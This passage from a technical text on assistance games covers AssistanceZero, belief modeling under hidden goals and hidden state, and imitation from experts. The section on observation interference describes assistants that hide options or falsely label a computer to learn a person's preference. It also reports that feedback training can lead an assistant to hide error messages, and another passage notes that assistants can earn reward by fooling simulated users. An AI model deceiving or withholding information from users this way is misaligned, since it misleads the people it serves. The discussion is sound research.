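The program plays many games with a simulated human and then adjusts the network to reduce the following loss, averaged over the steps of those games:

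$$
\begin{aligned}
&\lambda_1\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(V(h) - G\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log p(\theta \mid h)\\
&\quad + \lambda_4\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}\big) - \lambda_5 \log p(a_H \mid h) .
\end{aligned}
$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the weights $\lambda$ set the importance of each term. The first term moves the policy towards the search's choices, and the second moves the value towards $G$, the return that followed. The third and fifth reward the network for giving high probability to the true house and to the human's real action. The program can compute these terms because it chose the house, which the assistant never sees.

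The third term makes the output a belief. Suppose the same history occurs in many training games, and a certain location is stone in 70% of them. The prediction that minimizes the average of $-\log p$ is then 0.7, which is also the posterior probability under Bayes' rule. A perfectly trained network would thus reproduce the Bayesian belief without multiplying a prior by a likelihood. This belief is correct for the simulated human and the training houses, but real players and their houses may differ.

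The fourth term keeps the belief close to $p_{\text{old}}$, the network's prediction during the game. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the belief overfitted to the most recent houses. Without it, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%, although the margins of error overlap.

The search resembles POMCP but uses the network's predictions. At each node it picks the robot action with the highest

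$$Q(h,a_R) + c\,\pi(a_R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a} N(h,a)}}{1 + N(h,a_R)} ,$$

where $Q(h,a_R)$ is the average return so far. The policy head directs the search to promising actions, which is essential with thousands of actions and only 100 simulations per move. The program then draws a human action from the fourth head, works out the next state and estimates the reward. At a new node it uses the value head in place of random play, and it adds the result to the averages further up the tree. To narrow the choice further, the search first picks a type of action, such as placing a block, and only then a location and block type.

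POMCP draws a goal $\theta$ and then a human action that fits it. AssistanceZero reverses the order, drawing the human action first and then using the network to predict which goals fit it. Both methods preserve the dependence between the goal and the human's action.

### Two beliefs for one reward

In this game, the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the human's action and a part that depends on the robot's:

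$$R(s,a_H,a_R;\theta) = R_H(s,a_H;\theta) + R_R(s,a_R;\theta).$$

Write $b$ for the belief before the human's action and $b'$ for the belief after it. The simplest estimate averages both parts under $b'$. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use

$$\hat R = \sum_\theta b'(\theta)\, R_H(s,a_H;\theta) + \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R_R(s,a_R;\theta).$$

To see why the human's part needs the later belief, let $p(a_H)$ be the overall probability of the human's action. Bayes' rule says that $b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta) = p(a_H)\, b'(\theta)$, so the true expected reward from the human's action is

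$$\sum_\theta b(\theta) \sum_{a_H} \pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)\, R_H(s,a_H;\theta) = \sum_{a_H} p(a_H) \sum_\theta b'(\theta)\, R_H(s,a_H;\theta).$$

The right side describes the search, which draws $a_H$ with probability $p(a_H)$ and averages under $b'$. Averaging under $b$ instead would treat the human's choice of block as unrelated to the house they want.

The robot chooses its action without knowing $\theta$ or what the human is about to do. Its part of the reward doesn't contain $a_H$, so averaging it under $b'$ over all possible human actions gives

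$$\sum_{a_H} p(a_H) \sum_\theta b'(\theta)\, R_R(s,a_R;\theta) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R_R(s,a_R;\theta),$$

because the later beliefs average out to the present one. Both estimates therefore have the same mean, but the one that uses $b$ doesn't vary with the human action that the search happens to draw.

Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.6 that the planned house has a block at a certain spot. Placing one there earns 1 if it belongs and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is 0.2. A person steps left with probability 0.6 if their plan has this block and 0.4 if it doesn't. Under the later belief, placing the block has an expected reward of 0.38 in simulations where the person steps left and 0 in the rest. These estimates still average 0.2, but their standard deviation is 0.19, almost as large as the average. Under the earlier belief, the estimate is 0.2 every time. With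 few simulations per action, the variation under the later belief could determine whether the robot places the block.

The argument assumes that the network's beliefs after each possible human action average to its belief beforehand. Bayes' rule guarantees this for exact beliefs, but a trained network satisfies it only approximately. The trick also requires a reward that splits into two parts. If the robot holds a beam while the human nails it, neither action has value on its own, so the planner must average the whole reward under $b'$.

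### Results with a simulated builder

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistants in 1,000 games, using houses from the test set and a simulated human that imitates recorded players. The assistant's share below is what remains after subtracting its mistakes.

| Assistant | House completed | Human place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
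| PPO, standard version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The last row shows that the advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game. By the end of training, the policy head chose moves about as well as the search that trained it. In tests, the search ran only 20 simulations per move, roughly what an ordinary graphics card can run in real time. Memory of earlier steps made a much larger difference. A version of the network without it gave no useful help, as one would expect if the history is the only evidence about the house.

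AssistanceZero has no proof that it approaches the best possible assistant, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* credits it only with good results in practice. POMCP does have a guarantee, but it assumes that the starting belief is correct.

### Eight simulated humans

All of this depends on the simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated humans and compared them with recordings of five people playing 18 games in total. In half of the games, an experienced player helped them without seeing the plan.

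Two of the models learned to maximize reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model also got a bonus for varied behaviour, which makes it roughly a Boltzmann model. Three models learned to imitate the recordings, one from games played alone, one from games with a helper, and one from both. The last three used piKL, which runs a tree search for reward but favours actions to which the imitation model assigns high probability.

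| Human model | Prediction error, playing alone | Prediction error, with a helper | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation, games alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| Imitation, games with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
| Imitation, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, games alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, games with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
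| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

The prediction error is the cross entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action a person took. Assuming natural logarithms, an error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave that action a probability of about 15%, and an error of 12.23 means about one in 200,000. The reward-seeking models build far faster than people but predict them very badly. The imitation models predict people well but build more slowly than people because their small mistakes accumulate. The piKL models predict slightly less well than the imitation models but build at nearly human speed.

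Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight models. The assistants trained with piKL models were the best overall, and those trained with the two reward-seeking models were the worst. A piKL model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so its planning gives no value to teaching the assistant. Any teaching that the assistant learned to recognize must have come from the recordings.

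### Imitating a helper, and playing with real people

The piKL model trained on all games served as the simulated human in a comparison with two other ways to make an assistant. The first resembles the pretraining of a language model. An imitation model built houses in 10,000 games, and a network learned to predict that model's actions without seeing the plans. As an assistant, this network acts when it is confident about what the human will do next, much like an autocomplete tool. The second method fine-tuned this network on recordings of the experienced helper, using training settings chosen from 540 combinations.

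| Assistant | House completed | Human place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The fine-tuned assistant learned from only nine recorded games with a helper, while AssistanceZero practised for about eight million steps. The table therefore shows how much practice with a simulated human can add when examples of good help are scarce. It is weaker evidence about language models, whose developers have far more examples. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people would struggle to judge a single action such as a step to the left.

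In the study with real players, 16 people each built one house five times: once for practice, then alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. The order of the last four varied, and participants didn't know which helper they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several participants liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

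### What a belief about single blocks leaves out

The belief head outputs ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations. These 11,000 numbers replace a distribution over $10^{400}$ houses, and they leave out how the blocks depend on one another. For example, if the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all brick, the head gives each wall block a 50% chance of being stone, as it would if a separate coin toss decided each block.

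In this game, that loses less than it seems to. The reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs at that location, so calculating its expected value requires only the probabilities for that location. The assistant can also react correctly when the player places the first brick, because the network rereads the whole history after every real or simulated action and can learn that one brick makes brick likely for every other wall block.

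The missing information matters when the reward depends on a combination. Suppose a coding assistant has to write two functions, and the tests expect both to use the same date format. If two formats are equally likely, writing both functions in the first format passes with probability 0.5. An assistant that predicts the format separately for each function would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and estimate a probability of 0.25. It also couldn't sample a complete, consistent goal from its belief to show the user for confirmation.

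### The same game with a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues end by proposing a way to train chat assistants. Messages would be the actions, and the conversation so far would be the state. The hidden $\theta$ would be a written description of a task, drawn from a large collection. One language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real conversations, would play the user who has this task. Another would read the description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the assistant would not see the description, it would have a reason to ask questions. It would also have less reason to deceive the simulated user, since that would not mislead the judge.

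Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar design in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They extracted users' intentions from real chat logs and trained a small assistant with reinforcement learning in conversations of up to five turns. They gave the intention to the simulated user and the judges, but not to the assistant. They varied only the simulated user. One was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages.

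In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model did no better than the untrained one, winning 51% of comparisons. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user model won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-playing model. On a benchmark made from real conversations, a larger simulated user produced a better assistant only when that user was fine-tuned. The gains were largest in creative writing and editing. The two trained assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics and coding, where the answer depends less on understanding the user. As in Minecraft, the improvement came from using data from real people. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) had already found that assistant models are poor at playing users, and that assistants perform worse when the simulated user is more realistic.

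The later *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) drops the separate judge and takes rewards directly from the simulated user. This produced better assistants than rewards from an outside judge, with much less computation. But it removes the safeguard in the original proposal, because an assistant can now earn reward by fooling the simulated user.

These assistants have no explicit belief and don't search. Anything they infer about the user's intention is implicit in the network, so the results support training with a hidden goal but don't test planning with a belief.

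### Beliefs in words, and when to ask

Other systems represent the belief as a written list of possible goals. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes goals in plain English, such as "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy". Goals can be added or removed during a conversation, which is useful when people work out what they want as they talk. To rank the goals, the model compares them in pairs, and the program uses the wins and losses to estimate a success rate for each.

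In a small test with 30 multiple-choice questions, the pairwise method always found the correct answer when it was among the candidates, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate or for a set of probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method's accuracy fell to 33%, about the same as without any list of goals. The method has the same problem as the robot whose list left out part C, and nobody can write a complete list of goals in plain language.

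*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the calculation at the workbench. Its program, REVOIR, has a language model propose a few possible intentions and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, updates the weights after each answer, and estimates how good its best response would be. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

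In one test, the program planned meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When it had example users to learn from, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44%. The program also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Without the examples, it satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asks, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

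In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two versions that asked clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty, whether or not the answer would improve the response. With one of the language models, these versions were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could also correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total, because it sometimes answered first and waited for a correction when that was the better plan. Ordinary reasoning models didn't make this trade-off. With more reasoning effort, they generally asked fewer questions, apparently because they used the effort to compose an answer.

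REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users. It also needs a language model whose stated uncertainty reflects how likely it is to be wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that models placing a piece from unclear instructions asked for clarification more often when their stated beliefs were more spread out. But the spread predicted their mistakes too weakly to be a reliable basis for deciding when to ask.

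An assistant can also help without guessing the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (2025) train a coding assistant to increase the user's power to bring about whatever changes they want. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. At the workbench, an assistant with this aim would have reason to bring the tray, which leaves both parts within reach. But it would still have that reason with a belief of 0.99 that the person wants part A, when bringing part A alone would be better for them.

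## When the state of the world is hidden as well

So far, the robot could see everything except what the person wanted. Now suppose that parts A and B are in separate closed drawers, and only the person knows which drawer holds which part. Both arrangements are equally likely. As before, the person wants part A with probability 0.6. The right part earns 10, the wrong part loses 10, and a tray with the contents of both drawers earns 6.

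The person reaches for the left drawer. If people always reach for the part they want, two of the four combinations are no longer possible:

| Left drawer holds | Person wants | Belief before the reach | Belief after the reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A | B | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The robot still believes with probability 0.6 that the person wants A, so it has learned nothing about $\theta$. But in both remaining rows the left drawer holds the part the person wants, so fetching from it is certain to earn 10.

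A robot with separate beliefs about the world and the goal would miss this. After the reach, it would assign a probability of 0.6 to A being the wanted part and 0.6 to A being in the left drawer. Both numbers are correct, but multiplying them as if they were independent gives a probability of only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ that the left drawer holds the wanted part. Fetching from the left drawer then seems to be worth 0.4, so the robot brings the tray.

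The robot therefore needs a *joint belief* $b(s,\theta)$, with a probability for every pair of state and reward hypothesis. If it sees the human's action $a_H$ and then gets an observation $o$, whose probability $O(o \mid s')$ depends on the new state, Bayes' rule gives

$$b'(s',\theta) \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s b(s,\theta)\, \pi_H(a_H \mid s,\theta)\, T(s' \mid s,a_H,a_R).$$

When the robot could see the state, the transition probabilities cancelled, so only the human's choices were evidence about the reward. When the state is hidden, observations of the state can be evidence about the reward too. If the robot glimpses part A in the left drawer after the reach, its belief that the person wants A rises from 0.6 to 1. Before the reach, the same glimpse would have been no evidence about what the person wants. Evidence about the reward can also be evidence about the state. If the person says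 that they want B, the robot can conclude that B is in the left drawer.

### Watching someone who knows more

People seem to reason about such pairs too. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed 100 participants a player crossing a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and the keys were in closed boxes whose contents only the player knew. When a player who needed a blue key walked past a box, participants concluded that it held no blue key. A model that weighed every combination of gem and box contents correlated with their judgements at 0.93 for the player's goal and 0.92 for the player's beliefs about the boxes. A simpler model, in which players always move closer to their gem and never detour for a key, correlated at only 0.17 for the goal.

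How much a robot can learn about the world by watching someone depends on what that person wants. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) let participants either search for a hidden object themselves or, for a smaller penalty, watch an expert who knew where it was. On one map, participants watched for about six steps when the expert's route was informative, but stopped after about four when the expert turned out to be heading for a treasure that would reveal nothing useful.

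A robot doesn't always have to store the whole table of pairs. If its only job is to fetch the right object, it can keep a belief about where the *wanted* object is, which at the drawers is simply a probability of 1 for the left. He, Tellex and Liu (2026), in *LEGS-POMDP*, use this shortcut for a four-legged robot that searches for an object a person has described or pointed at. (It wouldn't be enough if the robot also had to bring the screws that fit the part.)

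In simulation, the robot found the object in 48% of runs without instructions, 62% with pointing, 71% with language and 89% with both. When the language and the pointing conflicted, success fell to 2%. In a separate test without instructions, two planners used the same exact belief. A tree search succeeded in 96% of runs, and a planner that always headed for the most likely location succeeded in 68%. When a limited set of samples replaced the exact belief, the rates fell to 45% and 21%. He and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but only as a demonstration.

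### A belief about what the person knows

The reach for the left drawer was conclusive only because the robot knew that the person knew what was inside. Suppose instead that the robot assigns probability $q$ to the person having looked in the drawers, and that someone who hasn't looked picks a drawer at random. After a reach to the left, the left drawer holds the wanted part with probability $0.5 + 0.5q$, and fetching from it earns $10q$ on average. The robot should fetch from the left drawer only if $q$ is above 0.6, and otherwise bring the tray.

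Before the reach, the four probabilities in the table do not depend on $q$. So even a correct joint belief over the world and the goal can be insufficient for planning. The robot also needs a belief about what the person has seen.

A robot can often infer where a person thinks objects are from where the person was looking. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a household robot that tracks objects with its own camera, then estimates which ones the person could have seen and, from that, where the person thinks they are.

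In *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning*, Hsu, Defranco and colleagues (2025) also let the robot change what the person knows. In their simulated kitchen, the cook has a 120-degree field of view and takes three time steps to notice something new. The robot sees the whole kitchen but doesn't know which job the cook will do next. If it puts an onion on the chopping board behind the cook's back, the cook may go and fetch another. So the robot first walks beside the cook for three time steps with the onion in view. In a user study, their planner led to fewer interruptions and redundant actions than one that assumed the cook could see everything.

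The planner scores actions with the QMDP approximation, which normally gives no value to information. But here the information is for the cook, whose next job depends on what they have noticed. The planner tries short random sequences of movements to find ones that change what the cook knows, then values the job the cook would do as a result.

### When private observations accumulate

In that kitchen, the robot sees everything the cook sees, so it can keep track of the cook's knowledge. In the drawer example, the person knows what the drawers contain and the robot doesn't. But the contents never change, so a planner can treat them as part of $\theta$. The planner then has four hypotheses instead of two, and the coordinator from the assistance game works as before.

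When the person keeps seeing new things that the robot can't, a belief over $\theta$ no longer summarizes what the robot needs to know, because two people with the same goal may act differently if they have seen different things. After ten private observations with two possible values each, the person could have any of 1,024 observation records. The coordinator's rule for the human must now specify an action for every combination of record and goal. With two goals and three actions, there are $3^{2048}$ such rules for a single step.

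If the robot also has private observations, the person can no longer compute the robot's belief, and the regress of beliefs about beliefs returns. Some systems cut the regress off. Each robot in *Where Do You Mean?* (2026) models what every teammate may know, but not what the teammate thinks the robot knows.

The general problem is the *decentralized POMDP* mentioned earlier, in which several agents share one reward but each acts on its own observations. The human's $\theta$ is then a part of the hidden state that one agent can see. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) prove in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether any plan can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete, even for two agents and a limited number of steps. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Bernstein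 and colleagues expect any exact planning method to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas exponential time is enough for a single agent with a hidden state.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square grid, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The game picks two squares at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its own square, and the team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule. A single agent who saw both squares would only need to name two tiles that fit together, but two agents who can't see each other's square can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the entire grid. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the game takes about 40 steps, while the plan has to cover more than a million squares.

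*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief. If a communication channel makes every observation public, the team faces an ordinary POMDP again. Just being able to send messages may not be enough, however. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied. They also found some easier classes, including goal-directed tasks that a planner can solve exactly in polynomial time.

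### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

When the person and the assistant each have private information, even an assistant that shares the person's aims may do best by showing them less. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but give the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, possibly by adding randomness, but not the reverse.

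In their main example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for programming graphics chips. Only some versions work with the rest of the person's software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove entries from the list. The person then installs one version, which earns 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. If three versions are available and one works, a person who sees the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the two that don't work, the person always succeeds. In this game, every optimal pair of policies involves hiding entries.

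The theorem that free information never hurts a single decision maker still holds in games with a shared reward, but it applies to the assistant's policy as a whole, not to each removal from the list. Each removal looks as if it gives the person less information. But a person who knows the assistant's policy can tell from the short list which versions work, and the full list doesn't show that. Neither list can be reconstructed from the other, so the policy as a whole doesn't give the person less information. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, never interferes. If another policy would tell the person more, the assistant can switch to it, and the person can ignore the extra detail and act as before.

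An assistant with nothing private to communicate doesn't need to interfere if the person plays optimally. In another example, an assistant installs software that works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the person shouldn't run the experiment. An optimal assistant turns the log on, which reveals its failures but raises the expected reward from 0 to 0.5. By contrast, Lang and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human feedback can give an assistant a reason to hide error messages.

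The need to hide CUDA versions also disappears if the assistant can send the person unlimited free messages. If it can only hide things, it faces a trade-off, because hiding also destroys information that only the person has. Emmons and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation where a person chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two random scores between 0 and 1. The person sees the first score, the assistant sees some of the second scores, and the assistant can only hide products. In 30,000 trials per setting, an assistant that saw none of the second scores did best by hiding nothing, and one that saw more of them had reason to hide more.

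When the assistant sees all five of its scores and the person always picks the best visible product, the averages can be calculated exactly. Hiding nothing gives 1.33, and hiding the two or three products with the lowest private scores gives 1.42. Hiding four gives 1.33 again, because the assistant then makes the whole choice without using what the person knows. A similar calculation gives an average of 1.48 if the two could share their scores.

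Even when the assistant can send messages, it still has a second reason to interfere, which is to find out what the person wants. Suppose a person is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand of processor. If both computers have ordinary processors and the assistant displays them honestly, the person's choice reveals only the brand preference. An assistant that falsely labels one of them as a graphics machine learns the more important preference, and can use it when it later has to choose for the person.

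In theory, the person could avoid this by using their choice as a code, picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics chips". Emmons and colleagues consider that implausible for someone who just wants the better computer. They prove that free communication in both directions removes the incentive, since the assistant can then learn the preference directly. In practice, messages take effort and people misunderstand them. The model also leaves out any harm from misleading the person beyond a slightly worse choice of computer.

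The third reason arises even when neither partner has private information. Suppose a person chooses between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual states which setting is better and by how much. A short summary states only which is better, so the person expects the better setting to be worth 4. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, the person earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

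The manual does worse because a person who learns that the difference is only 1 picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. Emmons and colleagues attribute the result to a long document being easier to misread, but the Boltzmann formula doesn't include the document's length. The result reverses at $\beta = 0.1$, where the person earns 2.39 with the summary and 2.60 with the manual, because learning that the difference is 7 now prevents more serious mistakes. An assistant that hides information to prevent mistakes therefore depends heavily on having the right human model.

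### Experts who can see what the robot cannot

Private knowledge also causes problems when a robot learns from recordings of an expert. A mechanic who knows what each drawer holds opens the correct one immediately, so no recording shows anyone checking. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that a learner who copies such an expert ends up with the expert's behaviour averaged over everything the learner can't see. It calls the resulting difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*.

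*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the imitation gap with a well-known puzzle. One of two doors hides gold, worth 10, and the other hides a tiger, which loses 100. The expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the right door. Over many demonstrations, the expert opens each door half the time, so a robot that copies this behaviour without knowing where the tiger is chooses at random and averages −45. If the robot can listen at the doors first, which loses 1, and always hears correctly, it can earn 9. But the expert never needs to listen, so no demonstration includes listening.

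The robot should therefore learn what the expert wants and make its own plan for getting it. Vuorio and colleagues do this in three stages:

1. Infer a distribution over reward functions from the demonstrations, using a Boltzmann model of an expert who knows the hidden facts.
2. Add a prior for the reward of information-gathering actions, such as listening.
3. Plan with the average reward function and a changing belief about the hidden facts.

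The third stage can use the average reward function because the robot gets no more evidence about the reward once it starts to act. It still has a reason to listen because it continues to learn about the state of the world.

The first stage has to consider the state of the world and the reward together, for the same reason as in the drawer example. In one experiment, the expert took a route with a penalty only when a better route was closed, which happened 90% of the time. A learner that ignored the closures inferred rewards that made the penalized route attractive, because the expert usually took it. A learner that inferred which routes had been open recovered rewards that led to the correct policy.

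The second stage is necessary because the demonstrations contain no evidence about how unpleasant listening is. If hearing is perfect, the size of the penalty hardly matters, since listening once is better than guessing as long as it loses less than 55 points. If hearing is right 85% of the time, opening the better door is worth an average of −6.5 points after listening once and 6.7 after listening twice with the same result, so the penalty affects how long the robot should keep listening. In the experiments, robots listened more and found the gold more often as the assumed reward for listening rose. When that reward was as high as the reward for gold, they never opened a door.

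The method also worked in a larger maze that the robot saw as an image. With a suitable prior, the robot did about as well as one given a hand-written reward, but without the prior it initially chose a door at random. Vuorio and colleagues did, however, give the robot information it would not have in a real workshop, namely the correct rule for updating its belief about the hidden facts and which states were safe to explore.

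### Teams with hidden goals and hidden facts

Recent robots combine these ideas in different ways, usually with heavy approximation. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025) describes a robot that plans in a POMDP to find out what a worker intends. The robot helped the worker despite noisy sensors and without explicit instructions.

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot steers people towards situations where different goals call for different next actions. It looks several steps ahead and weighs the information it would gain against progress on the task. This revealed people's goals earlier in a cooking task, where the robot could see everything. In a game of hide-and-seek, where the world was partly hidden, the robot caught the other player sooner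 than robots that searched at random or gave chase whenever they saw the player. That player was an opponent, so the game doesn't show how a partner would react to being steered.

Sharing information can also help the person directly. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), language models play both the human and the robot in a simulated home. The robot tends to finish first and leave the human working alone. Letting the partners see each other's state and exchange what they knew shortened this period for all four models tested, and more than halved it for two. The paper suggests that this addresses the problem more directly than giving the robot a larger share of the work.

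*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale et al., 2026) studies a team in which both partners have a private goal. A person and a robot arm build one structure from nine coloured pieces, and each has a picture of how it should look from their own side. Every move and spoken word is public, so the private information doesn't grow, and a coordinator could in principle find the best plan. But its rules would have to cover every possible sentence as well as every move. The paper instead uses a language model, which predicts what the person would do under each candidate picture and compares the predictions with what they did. A separate program checks that each proposed move is physically possible.

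In a pilot with five people, teams needed 5.2 steps on average with this inference and 6.4 without it. This is weak evidence because there were only four candidate pictures and the robot updated its belief only twice per task. The result was much clearer for a third robot, trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated partner. Two such policies solved all ten simulated tasks together, in five steps on average. Paired with a language model, the same kind of policy solved none, and four of the five people who worked with it gave up in frustration. The two policies had probably learned to rely on patterns in each other's actions that human partners did not share.

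## When the robot's model of the human is wrong

A robot can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still misread people, because an error in its human model distorts its belief about the reward function, and therefore its plan.

Suppose the robot at the workbench starts with even odds on parts A and B, and the person takes three steps to the left. Each step is really 1.5 times as likely from someone who wants A as from someone who wants B. The odds on A should therefore rise to $1.5^3 = 3.375$ to 1, a belief of 0.77 in A. Bringing part A is then worth 5.43, and the tray is worth 6, so the tray is the better choice.

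Now suppose the robot overestimates how carefully people choose their steps. It assumes that people who want A step left with probability 0.9 and people who want B with probability 0.1, a ratio of 9. Three steps raise its odds to 729 and its belief to 0.999. It brings part A and expects to earn 9.97. The opposite mistake is possible too. Here is what each robot earns on average after three steps:

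| | Robot assumes a ratio of 1.5 | Robot assumes a ratio of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| True ratio is 1.5 | Tray: 6 | Part A: 5.43 |
| True ratio is 9 | Tray: 6 | Part A: 9.97 |

Overconfidence loses only 0.57 here, because after three steps part A is nearly as good as the tray. It does more damage after a single step, when the overconfident robot has a belief of 0.9 and brings part A, which is really worth 2. Overconfidence also stops the robot from asking questions. If a question subtracts 1 and always gets a correct answer, a robot with the right model asks after the third step and earns 9. The overconfident robot estimates that asking would lose it nearly a point.

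More evidence eventually corrects both robots' best guesses, since the robots are wrong only about how strongly a step to the left points to A. More evidence doesn't help a robot that is wrong about whether the step points to A. Suppose a crate blocks the direct way to part B, so people who want B also step left 60% of the time. A robot that doesn't allow for the crate still uses 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. After 100 steps, 60 of them to the left, its odds on A are more than 3,000 to 1, although the steps provide no evidence for A.

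The robot can also count the same evidence several times. If the person decided once to walk left and the three steps carried out that decision, the robot's belief in A should be 0.6 instead of 0.77.

### Why the robot should expect some mistakes

In their navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how reliable the robot expects the human to be, using a parameter $\lambda$ that has the same role as $\beta$. The robot's regret was lowest at intermediate values of $\lambda$.

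A robot learns nothing from a person's path if it expects the person to move at random. If it expects the person to move perfectly, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path. In the paperclip task, for example, perfectly rational people with $\theta = 0.1$ and $\theta = 0.45$ both make two staples when they think only of their own two items, so the robot can't tell them apart. Under the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$, they make two staples 61% and 37% of the time, respectively, so that choice is evidence for the stronger preference for staples.

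The simulated human in this experiment was the teacher, who made no random mistakes, so the robot did best with a model that was, strictly speaking, false. The experiment shows which assumption makes a robot easy to teach, but a designer would need data from real people to find out which assumption describes them.

### People who are still learning what they like

Chan and colleagues drop the assumption that people know their own reward function. In their experiments, a simulated person has four options, each of which gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and 0 otherwise. In each of 50 rounds, the person requests an option and the robot decides which one they get. The person sees the reward, but the robot sees only the requests.

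If the person knows the best option and makes only occasional mistakes, the robot can provide whatever they have requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this robot's expected regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts.

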